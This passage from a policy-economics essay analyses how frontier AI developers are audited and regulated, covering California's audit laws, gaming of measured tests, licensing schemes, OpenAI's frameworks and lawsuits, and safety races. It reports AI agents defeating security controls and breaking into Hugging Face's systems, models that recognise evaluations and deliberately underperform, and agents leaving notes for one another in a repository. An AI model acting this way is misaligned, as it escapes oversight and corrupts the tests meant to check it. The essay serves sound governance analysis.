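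The registry law became weaker on one point as it went through the legislature. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they take part in the audit, so an auditor hoping for a well-paid job at the developer only has to wait until the report is finished. But the law does raise x and L by letting people report an auditor's misconduct, protecting whistleblowers inside audit firms and allowing the state to remove offenders from the registry.

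The current arrangements differ from Gujarat's mainly in who selects the auditor and who checks the work.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | Random draw | Common fund | Engineering colleges, on 20% of readings |
| California's two laws | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | State agency, through applications and complaints |
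| Illinois | The developer | The developer | State officials can read the report |
| White House accord | The developer | The developer | Nobody named |
| Federal discussion draft | The developer, from licensed verifiers | The developer | A federal center receives the results and can revoke licences |

The federal draft, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would require a large developer to hire a licensed verifier twice a year. The verifier would also judge whether the developer's safety framework is adequate, which goes further than Illinois. The accord's auditor has the weakest position because its client can also choose what the audit covers.

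Newsom soon sought measures beyond the laws he had just signed. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites cases in which AI agents worked to defeat companies' security protocols. According to Moses, it directed state agencies to speed up work on the audit laws and to prepare recommendations on mandatory verification and embedded auditors, who would work inside a developer. SB 813 gives the agency until January 2028 to write its criteria for verifiers, while Moses puts the deadline at May 2027.

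Embedded auditors could notice much that visitors would miss, such as agents leaving notes for one another in a software repository, but they would also socialise with the people they were checking. Duflo and colleagues cite work by Bazerman and others, who argued that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are more encouraging, because auditors there changed their reports when their incentives changed, but they spent only about three days a year at each plant. Boeing's authorised employees are a closer comparison. Embedded auditors would probably need the state to pay them, choose their postings and move them regularly.

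The recommendations came out in November. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that they call for independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, and that Newsom plans another order so agencies can prepare before any law passes.

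### Access, redactions and pooled money

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues set out a fuller plan, in which outside auditors would use deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims. The plan grades audits by level of assurance, from a time-limited examination to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. With these grades, an auditor that had barely looked could no longer present its report as equal to a thorough one.

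When auditors get deep access, everyone else must rely on a report with parts missing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. Anthropic published those reports with some passages removed. A company may have good reasons to remove passages, such as protecting security measures, but it could also remove whatever embarrasses it.

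Anthropic has proposed a partial solution. Its policy framework of June 2026, which the Assembly committee's analysis quotes at length, would give evaluators the unredacted report and access to the company's most capable models. Evaluators would publish a review covering whether the redactions were appropriate and whether they mattered, and would be free to criticise the developer's conduct during the review. Readers still couldn't see the redacted text, but somebody outside the company could tell them whether it changed the conclusion.

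The framework also suggests government money or pooled funding, so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. This is one of Gujarat's four changes, and notably, a developer is asking for it. But pooled money wouldn't remove R entirely. An evaluator that takes no fees still needs the developer's permission to see the next model, and it may soften a report to keep that permission. Evaluators would need a legal right to see models before they could be as harsh as they liked without risking losing access.

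### Legal protection for companies that pass

Some proposals rely much more heavily on private verifiers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean Ball, 2025) proposed that the government license private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models.

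There is a good case for using private bodies to set standards. They can pay the salaries that AI specialists expect, and can revise a standard much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Courts would have to decide, after the harm has happened, what counts as reasonable care for a technology that few judges know well. The offer of legal protection also gives developers a reason to accept standards they would otherwise avoid, without a federal agency having to write them.

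The main objection is that verifiers would compete on leniency. Suppose the protection is worth $50 million a year to a developer. A strict verifier requires $30 million of safety work and a relaxed one requires $5 million. Both certificates give the same protection, so the developer saves $25 million by choosing the relaxed verifier and can afford to pay it a generous fee. The strict verifier must lower its standards or lose its clients. The growth of Fitch suggests that this could happen even among established firms with reputations to protect.

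If legal protection means that certified developers face fewer lawsuits, x falls as R rises, because a lawsuit may expose a poor audit along with the developer's mistakes. The government's supervision of the verifiers would have to make up for both changes. The government could repeat some of the verifiers' work. It could also withdraw legal protection from a verifier's clients when it revokes the verifier's licence, which would give developers a reason to avoid verifiers with bad reputations.

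California's final law offers much less. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can cite a favorable audit in court, but the other side can show that the audit was poor. Lawsuits thus remain a check on auditors, but developers have only a modest reason to volunteer for an audit.

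## How developers fit their conduct to the wording of the rules

An auditor can easily check whether a developer ran a listed safety test on the date it reported, but will find it much harder to check whether the developer looked properly for dangers that nobody had listed. A developer that wants a clean report therefore has a reason to move people from that search to the listed tests.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that when a worker or firm has two tasks and others can measure only one, a stronger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the other. One of their examples was schoolteachers, who may neglect to teach creative thinking if their pay depends on pupils' test scores.

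In a small version of the model, m is the number of weeks of staff time a developer spends on listed tests, and u is the number it spends searching for unlisted dangers. Each week of either is worth a to the company, which would rather not sell a dangerous product. The regulator adds w for each week of listed tests, for example by making a fine less likely. Each further week costs more than the last, and because the same specialists do both jobs, more of one makes the other costlier. With a simple cost function, the company's payoff is

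a(m + u) + wm − ½m² − ½u² − ½mu.

The company adds weeks of each task until another week would cost as much as it brings in. That happens when m + ½u = a + w and u + ½m = a, so **m = ⅔a + 1⅓w** and **u = ⅔a − ⅔w**. The table uses a = 9, and its last column assumes that a week of searching prevents three times as much harm as a week of listed tests.

| Regulator's reward (w) | Weeks of listed tests | Weeks of searching | Total weeks | Harm prevented |
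|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 22 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 20 |
| 9 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The reward triples the number of tests, which a regulator who counted tests would see as an improvement, but every two extra weeks of tests take away one week of searching. The reward therefore does harm whenever a week of searching is worth more than two weeks of tests. It probably helps with a danger that everybody understands, because searching is worth less there. It is more likely to do harm with a danger that nobody had listed, such as agents leaving one another notes in a software repository.

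Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a weak reward, or none, can be better than a strong one when important work goes unmeasured. They also suggested giving measured and unmeasured work to different people. A developer could do this by keeping a search team with its own budget, which managers couldn't divert when an audit was due.

### Good behaviour on test days

Volkswagen took the distortion much further. Its diesel cars had to meet strict American limits on nitrogen oxides, but doing so on the road would have required more expensive parts or worsened performance. Its engineers instead wrote software that detected the official laboratory test from signs such as the steering wheel's position, and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

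Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the gap in 2014 because they drove the cars with portable instruments on board. One Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed the gap, even with an honest tester, because the cars passed that test every time. Repeat checks like those that helped in Gujarat can therefore catch an auditor who misreports a reading, but not a product that behaves differently during a test.

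An AI model can do something similar without any special software. In the framework discussed below, OpenAI says that a model at its lowest level of "loss of control" risk can, for example, recognise an evaluation if prompted and "may subtly underperform when instructed".

Most distortions are smaller and legal. American rules let many air-quality stations measure particulates only once every six days, on a calendar published in advance. Using satellite data, Eric Zou (2021) found in *Unwatched Pollution* that pollution around those stations was about 1.6% lower on monitored days than on unmonitored days. If the gap is the same all year, an official average based only on monitored days understates the true average by about 1.3%.

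That gap is small, but it was larger when pollution was high and an area risked breaking the federal standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments were helping to lower the readings. Those governments are a layer of oversight themselves, but they also had a reason to look good to the federal government. A state that wants to keep AI companies, or to show that its new law works, could likewise come to want favorable monitoring results.

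Unannounced checks would make it harder for developers to comply only when an inspection is scheduled. Detecting cheating like Volkswagen's, whose software fully controlled emissions only during tests, requires evidence from ordinary use. For an AI model, that means records of what it does for customers and inside the company.

### Tests that an unsafe firm would avoid

A regulator could also design a test that companies with unsafe products would choose not to take. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) works out when this is possible. In its model, a company pays an entry fee and picks a licence from a menu. Each licence limits how much the company may earn based on how its AI model performs on test data, and the same overall cap applies to every licence. The scheme succeeds if companies that break the safety requirement can't expect to recover the fee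 under any licence, while every company that meets it can find a profitable one. Unsafe companies then choose to stay out, without the regulator needing access to their private information.

One of the experiments uses a fee of 15 and a revenue cap of 250. The simplest licence would let a company earn 250 if its model passes and nothing if it fails. If an unsafe model has at most a 6% chance of passing by luck, its expected revenue is at most 0.06 × 250 = 15, which only just covers the fee. A safe model that passes 60% of the time has an expected revenue of 150. In general, to keep unsafe models from being profitable on average, their chance of passing must be no higher than C/R, where C is the fee and R is the revenue cap.

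This condition is hard to meet for frontier AI. If a licence to sell a model is worth $10 billion and an unsafe model passes the test 5% of the time, the fee has to be $500 million. With a $1 million fee, the test would have to pass no more than one unsafe model in 10,000, and it is hard to imagine a test for dangerous capabilities being that reliable.

A developer can also pass a checklist by combining models that each fail it. Suppose a model must score above 70 on both refusing to help with weapons and refusing to help with hacking. Model A scores 100 and 50, and model B scores 50 and 100, so both fail. But a developer that sends each request to A or B with equal probability will average 75 on both tests and pass.

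Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme of this kind can work only if every blend of forbidden results is also forbidden (formally, the set of forbidden results must be closed and convex). A checklist usually breaks this condition. The regulator could forbid all blends of failing models, but it would then have to refuse an honest company's single model that scored 75 on both tests, because the evidence looks the same as for a blend. Or it could set one threshold for the average of the two scores, which would let a company make up for a bad hacking score with a good weapons score.

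In one simulation, a regulator banned three particular patterns of results, and a company got its licence by mixing them in equal parts. Banning the mixtures too stopped the company from getting a licence. In another experiment, a model that identified birds partly by whether the photograph showed water couldn't earn back its fee, while a model trained to rely less on the background earned as much as the cap allowed.

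All this assumes that companies know how good their models are and that the tested model behaves like the one on sale. Volkswagen's cars, which detected emissions tests and polluted less during them, would have qualified for the best licence on the menu. Singh and colleagues allow for evidence that arrives over time, such as continuous monitoring of a model's answers, which would be much harder to game than a single examination. Even so, monitoring wouldn't help much against a disaster that happens once in a billion conversations.

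### Rules that developers write for themselves

Under American state law, the developer largely chooses both how its models are tested and what counts as passing. SB 53 then requires it to do what its own safety framework promises. This improves on voluntary promises, which a developer could quietly drop at little legal risk. But the law penalizes developers only for breaking promises, not for leaving them out, so it also gives them a reason to word their frameworks carefully.

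Suppose, using invented numbers, that a precise promise to run a particular test before every release earns a developer $2 million a year in goodwill from customers and officials. In one year out of four, something goes wrong, and keeping the promise would delay a launch, costing $20 million. A vague promise to run "appropriate" tests earns no goodwill, but nobody can prove that the developer broke it.

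| Loss from breaking a precise promise | In a bad year, the developer | Average yearly cost of a precise promise | Wording it prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Breaks it | $0.25 million | Precise |
| $12 million | Breaks it | $3 million | Vague |
| $40 million | Keeps it and delays | $5 million | Vague |

If the penalty is small, the developer makes a precise promise and breaks it when convenient. Once the penalty passes $8 million, it stops making the promise. Raising fines can therefore backfire when the firm writes the rule, even though the same fine might work well for a state-written rule. If the law required the test, the developer in the last row would run it every year.

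SB 53 sets some limits on vagueness beyond its list of required topics. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. With each new model, a large developer must also publish a summary of the risk assessments it made under its framework and their results. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, lists how much detail frameworks should contain among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

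### OpenAI's two frameworks

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first public dispute over a framework, which came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, its own system for classifying dangerous models. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

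OpenAI replied that a model needed the safeguards only if it combined high cyber risk with the ability to work alone for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode read the same documents and found them unambiguous. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the episode especially embarrassing "given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

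In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it named as its framework under SB 53. The document covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It describes three tiers of capability for three of these risks. A model in the top tier for loss of control beats the best human experts at most complex projects, and its developer can't rule out that it is evading human control.

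In September, the Midas Project made a new accusation against OpenAI, alleging at least three violations that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6, then GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier for any of the four risks. It had published assessments under the older Preparedness Framework, which rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. But according to the Midas Project, that framework does not assess loss of control.

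OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as explaining how its practices fit particular legal duties.

OpenAI can defend itself against part of the accusation by pointing to its wording. It wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but it never promised to publish a tier number. It couldn't have assigned a tier for harmful manipulation, because the framework has no table of tiers for that risk and describes the company's approach as "exploratory". The framework also describes most of the tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

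The complaint about loss of control is harder to answer. OpenAI wrote, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of that risk. If it did so for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the result, and if it didn't, it departed from its framework. OpenAI could still argue that its reports cover the subject under other headings. The Midas Project is a private group whose reading isn't binding, so a court or the state's lawyers would have to decide.

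The framework as a whole is worded much like the vague column of the table. The word "appropriate" appears more than a dozen times in 20 pages. OpenAI "may" consult outside experts. It will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it decides for itself what is acceptable. It also uses "holistic judgment" to decide whether a model has reached a new risk threshold. Its statement that models run in closed environments "with restricted egress by default" (limited outgoing connections) would arguably stay true even after a model had found a way out.

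OpenAI also wrote that it will keep using the Preparedness Framework where its practices "go beyond current legal requirements". It can therefore put its more ambitious promises in a document that it doesn't present as its framework under California law. A cautious lawyer might well have recommended this separation after the February dispute.

A more innocent explanation is that the European code of practice calls for developers to address the same four risks, and the older framework didn't cover all of them. OpenAI says the new document applies the relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report that a year earlier the company had stopped treating one of the four, mass manipulation and disinformation, as a critical risk. Regulators got manipulation back on the list, but it has no tiers,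 and they couldn't make the company say anything measurable about it.

### Investigations and lawsuits

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's own account in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. By early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Iowa's had sent OpenAI a letter telling it to preserve its records and saying that the company "may have violated" state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena on 24 August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

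California opened a formal investigation and served its own subpoena at the end of September, according to the state Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued on 16 November.

The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance as legal grounds, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Public nuisance is an old doctrine against conduct that endangers or obstructs the community at large. SB 53 could still matter to the case, because an unfair competition claim can rest on the breach of another law.

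These older laws are useful to the state. A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on what the developer promised, so careful drafting is little protection against it. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements anywhere, including blog posts and safety reports that are not part of a legal framework. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts decide what counts as a violation. If a court counted each of 100,000 misled customers separately, the maximum would be $250 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. California also wants a court order to stop the risky testing, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

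California makes these allegations, none of which a court has yet tested:

- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, with safeguards removed and without proper oversight.
- It ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.
- It broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its monitoring.
- It obstructed the investigation, answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

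The state also says that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is stronger evidence than the rest, but it is still one side's account, and how much it shows depends largely on what counts as losing control. The OpenAI statement that Barmann quotes doesn't dispute the number. A company spokesperson said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified, and that the company had worked constructively with the state. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

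Florida had sued in June over a different issue, ChatGPT's effect on its users. The state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, put speed and profit ahead of safety and released a product that encourages self-harm and violence. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists ten counts, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability and, again, public nuisance. Suing Altman personally is notable because a chief executive can't treat a judgment against himself as a cost of doing business as easily as a company can.

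Other inquiries have not yet led to accusations. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. The European AI Office also asked questions without bringing charges in its first formal requests, which Mätzler dated to 24 August 2026.

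California sued quickly, about four months after the break-in, but the incident was already public by then. The Midas Project's complaint in February concerned a possible breach before any known harm, and the Attorney General's office told Nolan only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and couldn't comment on investigations. If developers conclude that the state sues over disasters but not over departures from a framework, SB 53 adds little to the laws California already had.

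### How well developers kept earlier promises

Before any of these laws, 16 companies had made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as outside testing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

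A zero on that commitment means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of the protection they were looking for. The company may still have protected its models, and it may have good reasons not to describe its security measures. OpenAI's high score, by contrast, may overstate its safeguards. The company published a great deal, but a year later it was defending itself against a state that accused it of misleading the public about them. The scores measure disclosure and are weaker evidence of the safety work behind it.

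Companies also scored poorly in later assessments. The average score in the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Changes in the companies and questions covered may explain part of the fall. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published its *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of experts gave no company more than a C+. The panel graded companies' practices in general, so its grades don't measure broken promises.

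Companies kept, or at least showed that they had kept, about half of their promises when nobody enforced them, which gives some support to laws like SB 53. But this record is a poor guide to what companies will do once promises are enforceable, because they will write different promises.

### Would a developer rather not know?

A duty to report problems gives a company a reason not to look for them. In Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's model in *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), companies that must disclose whatever they learn about their products do less research than companies that can withhold bad news. Mandatory disclosure shows the public more of what companies know, but companies know less, so either rule can be better.

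In this example, a model has a 20% chance of a serious hidden fault. A thorough search costs the developer $1 million and always finds the fault if there is one, and a repair costs $10 million. If the developer doesn't search, a fault has a 30% chance of coming to light anyway, which costs the developer $60 million. Not searching therefore costs 20% × 30% × $60 million = $3.6 million on average. The figures below are also averages, in millions of dollars.

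| Rule | Cost of looking | Cost of not looking | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 1 + 20% × 10 = 3 | 3.6 | Looks, and repairs quietly |
| Duty to report, which costs $20 million | 1 + 20% × 30 = 7 | 3.6 | Doesn't look |
| Duty to report, which costs $2 million | 1 + 20% × 12 = 3.4 | 3.6 | Looks |
| Costly report, but $120 million if an unsought fault surfaces | 7 | 20% × 30% × 120 = 7.2 | Looks |

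The second row is worse for everyone than having no duty at all, because nobody learns of the fault or repairs it. The state can get companies to search again by ensuring that they lose little when they report honestly, or by being much harsher on companies that never looked than on those that looked and admitted the fault.

SB 53 has some of this weakness, because the 15 days for reporting an incident start when the developer discovers it. The Act also defines incidents narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody might therefore fall outside the duty to report. The narrow definition does at least reduce the number of discoveries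 a developer has reason to fear.

There is no public evidence that a frontier developer has deliberately avoided finding problems. The closest is California's allegation that OpenAI learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack, though carelessness could easily explain that. But the lawsuit has given other developers more reason not to look for problems, because a developer with poorer logs would have had fewer incidents to disclose. OpenAI could tell the state about more than 80 incidents only because somebody had identified and counted them, and the number soon appeared in the complaint and in headlines.

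Environmental regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades. Under the EPA's audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own checks, reports it within 21 days and repairs it can avoid the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by not complying. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities which reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Because these facilities chose to report, they may already have been more conscientious than others.

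A similar rule for AI would have to distinguish a near miss from a disaster, and would work only alongside a duty to monitor. After the break-in, OpenAI said that California's rules should go beyond reporting, according to Fortune (2026), and it has since called for stronger monitoring and security standards across the industry. If the law required developers to log what their agents do during tests and to keep the logs, a company could no longer avoid reporting an incident by not monitoring for it, and inspectors could read the logs as well as the framework.

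## Competition between developers and the temptation to cut safety

Keeping better logs and searching for hidden faults take time, and a developer that does this work may lose customers to one that doesn't. How much a developer gains by cutting safety work therefore depends partly on what its rivals do, which the earlier models mostly left out.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be cautious or careless with their next model. If both are cautious, each earns 3. If both are careless, neither gets ahead, and accidents and public anger leave each with 1. If only one is careless, it releases first and earns 5, while the other earns 0. Let d be the expected penalty for carelessness. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

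| | B is cautious | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | 3, 3 | 0, 5 − d |
| A is careless | 5 − d, 0 | 1 − d, 1 − d |

Without a penalty, A earns more by being careless whatever B does, getting 5 rather than 3 if B is careful and 1 rather than 0 if B is careless. B is in the same position, so both are careless and each earns 1, when each could have earned 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The penalty has to be fairly large to solve it.

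| Expected penalty | Best reply to a cautious rival | Best reply to a careless rival | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Careless | Careless | Both careless |
| Between 1 and 2 | Careless | Cautious | One cautious, one careless |
| Above 2 | Cautious | Cautious | Both cautious |

A penalty of 0.9 costs both developers money without making either safer. At a penalty of 1.5, there is an equilibrium in which one developer is careless and earns 3.5 while the other is cautious and earns nothing. Neither wants to be the cautious one. If they can't agree on who will be, they may end up in another equilibrium, in which each is careless half the time and both are careless in a quarter of cases.

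A penalty that applies to only one developer has a similar result. If A faces an expected penalty of 2.5 and B faces none, A is cautious and earns 0 while B is careless and earns 5. American developers worry that their Chinese rivals are in B's position. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American systems. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The payoffs make the worry reasonable, but only if customers are willing to buy from the careless developer.

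### Playing the game more than once

Frontier developers meet again with every release, so a developer that cuts corners now may face careless rivals later. Suppose each developer stays cautious as long as the other does, and becomes careless for good after the other's first lapse. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to its next release compared with this one. Constant caution is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A lapse earns 5 once and 1 every time afterwards, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Caution is at least as good when

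3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so **δ ≥ ½**.

Two developers that care enough about the future can therefore both stay cautious without a regulator or a contract. A regulator can still make this easier. With an expected penalty d below 1, the condition becomes δ ≥ (2 − d)/4, so a penalty of 0.8, which achieves nothing in a single round, lowers the required weight on the future from 0.5 to 0.3. Small fines may therefore be more useful than they appear in a single round, provided the developers already have some reason to cooperate.

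The weight δ includes the chance that there will be another round. Suppose a developer values the next release at 90% of this one, but thinks there is a 30% chance that somebody will have won the race by then. Its δ is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and caution can last. If it raises that estimate to 50%, δ falls to 0.45 and caution breaks down. Caution also breaks down if both developers know which release will be the last. Nobody can punish a lapse on the last release, so both will be careless then. They then have nothing to lose by being careless on the release before it, and so on back to the first.

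Some people in the industry think the race could end suddenly, if AI becomes able to improve itself and one company pulls permanently ahead. OpenAI reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks the rapid rise of machine intelligence, including this possibility, calls for "extreme caution". But a developer that believes the race will end soon has less reason to fear retaliation from its rivals.

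Caution also depends on rivals noticing lapses. If B needs two releases to discover that A has been careless, A earns 5 twice before its payoff falls, and the condition becomes δ² ≥ ½, or δ ≥ 0.71. Laws that make developers publish their tests and incidents can therefore help them police one another, even if the state never fines anyone.

### Races that somebody wins

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016) modelled a one-off race with a single winner. Each team has a capability, c, which depends on luck, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

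A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity towards its rivals. At e = 0 the team is as happy for a rival to win safely as to do so itself, and at e = 1 it minds a rival's safe win as much as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing safety slightly below s − Δ, for a payoff of roughly s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. It holds back as long as s − Δ is no more than (1 − e)s, so the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.2, the same lead is enough for complete safety.

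The teams might instead not know any team's capability, including their own. If capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each of n teams chooses s = 1/(ne), again up to a maximum of 1. The next table compares this with the case where every team knows every team's capability, averaged over possible capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows all capabilities |
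|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Disaster becomes more likely when there are more rivals and when there is more enmity between them. Armstrong and his colleagues were more surprised to find that it also becomes more likely when developers know where they stand in the race. A developer that knows its lead is narrow also knows that taking many safety precautions could lose it that lead.

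This is compatible with the repeated game, where developers needed to watch one another, because the two games involve different information. Knowing how much safety work a rival does helps to keep everyone cautious, while knowing how close it is to winning makes the race more desperate. Disclosure laws would ideally require developers to report the tests they ran and the incidents they had, but less about what their unreleased models can do. These are hard to separate, because a useful risk assessment describes the model's abilities. The secrecy of the federal pre-release review annoys outsiders, but it may help by keeping rivals from learning about those abilities.

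The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts. Real developers that come second still have customers, and they can speed up by hiring people or buying chips as well as by skipping tests.

The Anh Han and colleagues (2020) asked in *To Regulate or Not* when a race needs regulation at all. Developers in their model copy whatever has worked for others. Careless teams move s times as fast as safe ones (s now means speed), but each has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains. When the prize is large and close, everyday profits hardly matter. Taking the whole prize at the safe speed as 1, the payoffs per unit of time are:

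- ½ each when two safe teams compete;
- ½s(1 − p) each when two careless teams compete;
- s(1 − p) for a careless team against a safe one, which gets nothing.

Developers as a group do better with safety when ½ > ½s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/s. But safe behaviour tends to spread by itself only if it earns more than carelessness against an even mix of safe and careless rivals, which requires ½ > 1½ × s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

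If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds for the risk of disaster are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, careless teams fail so often that others stop copying them, and a rule adds little. Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though everyone would be better off if all teams were careful, so regulation helps. Below 33%, developers gain more from speed than they lose from disasters, and requiring safety slows useful work. When the prize is further away, Han and colleagues again find that safety rules are needed only under some conditions, and that encouraging risk would do more good under others.

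These calculations count the developers' gains and losses but not the harm to everyone else. A 10% chance of disaster is well within the range where developers gain from moving fast. Accepting that risk is sensible if the disaster is a failed product, but hardly anyone outside the race would accept it if the disaster is a pandemic. The case for regulation therefore starts at a lower probability of disaster when outsiders bear more of the damage.

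### Would customers and courts reward safety anyway?

The payoff of 5 for a lone careless developer may be too high. Its customers could leave, victims could sue it, and a hospital or bank might pay extra for a model it trusts. If these effects reduce the payoff from carelessness by more than 2, the dilemma disappears even without a regulator.

Customers would first need to know which developers are careless. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which customers learn this from the news. They can adopt every product, adopt none, or follow one of two kinds of news outlet. A good outlet investigates and is usually right, but customers pay for it. A bad outlet is free but no more accurate than a coin toss. Developers and customers gradually copy whatever works best for others like them.

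In the paper's main example, a developer earns 0.4 from each adoption and pays 0.1 to make the product safe. The payoffs below are averages per user the developer meets.

| What users do | Safe developer earns | Careless developer earns |
|---|---|---|
| Follow an outlet that is right 90% of the time | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Follow an outlet that is right 60% of the time | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Adopt everything | 0.30 | 0.40 |

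Good reporting can therefore make safety profitable. But once most products are safe, users see no point in paying for news about them and start adopting every product. Careless developers then multiply until users want the news again. This resembles the inspection game, except that the public, rather than an agency, loses interest.

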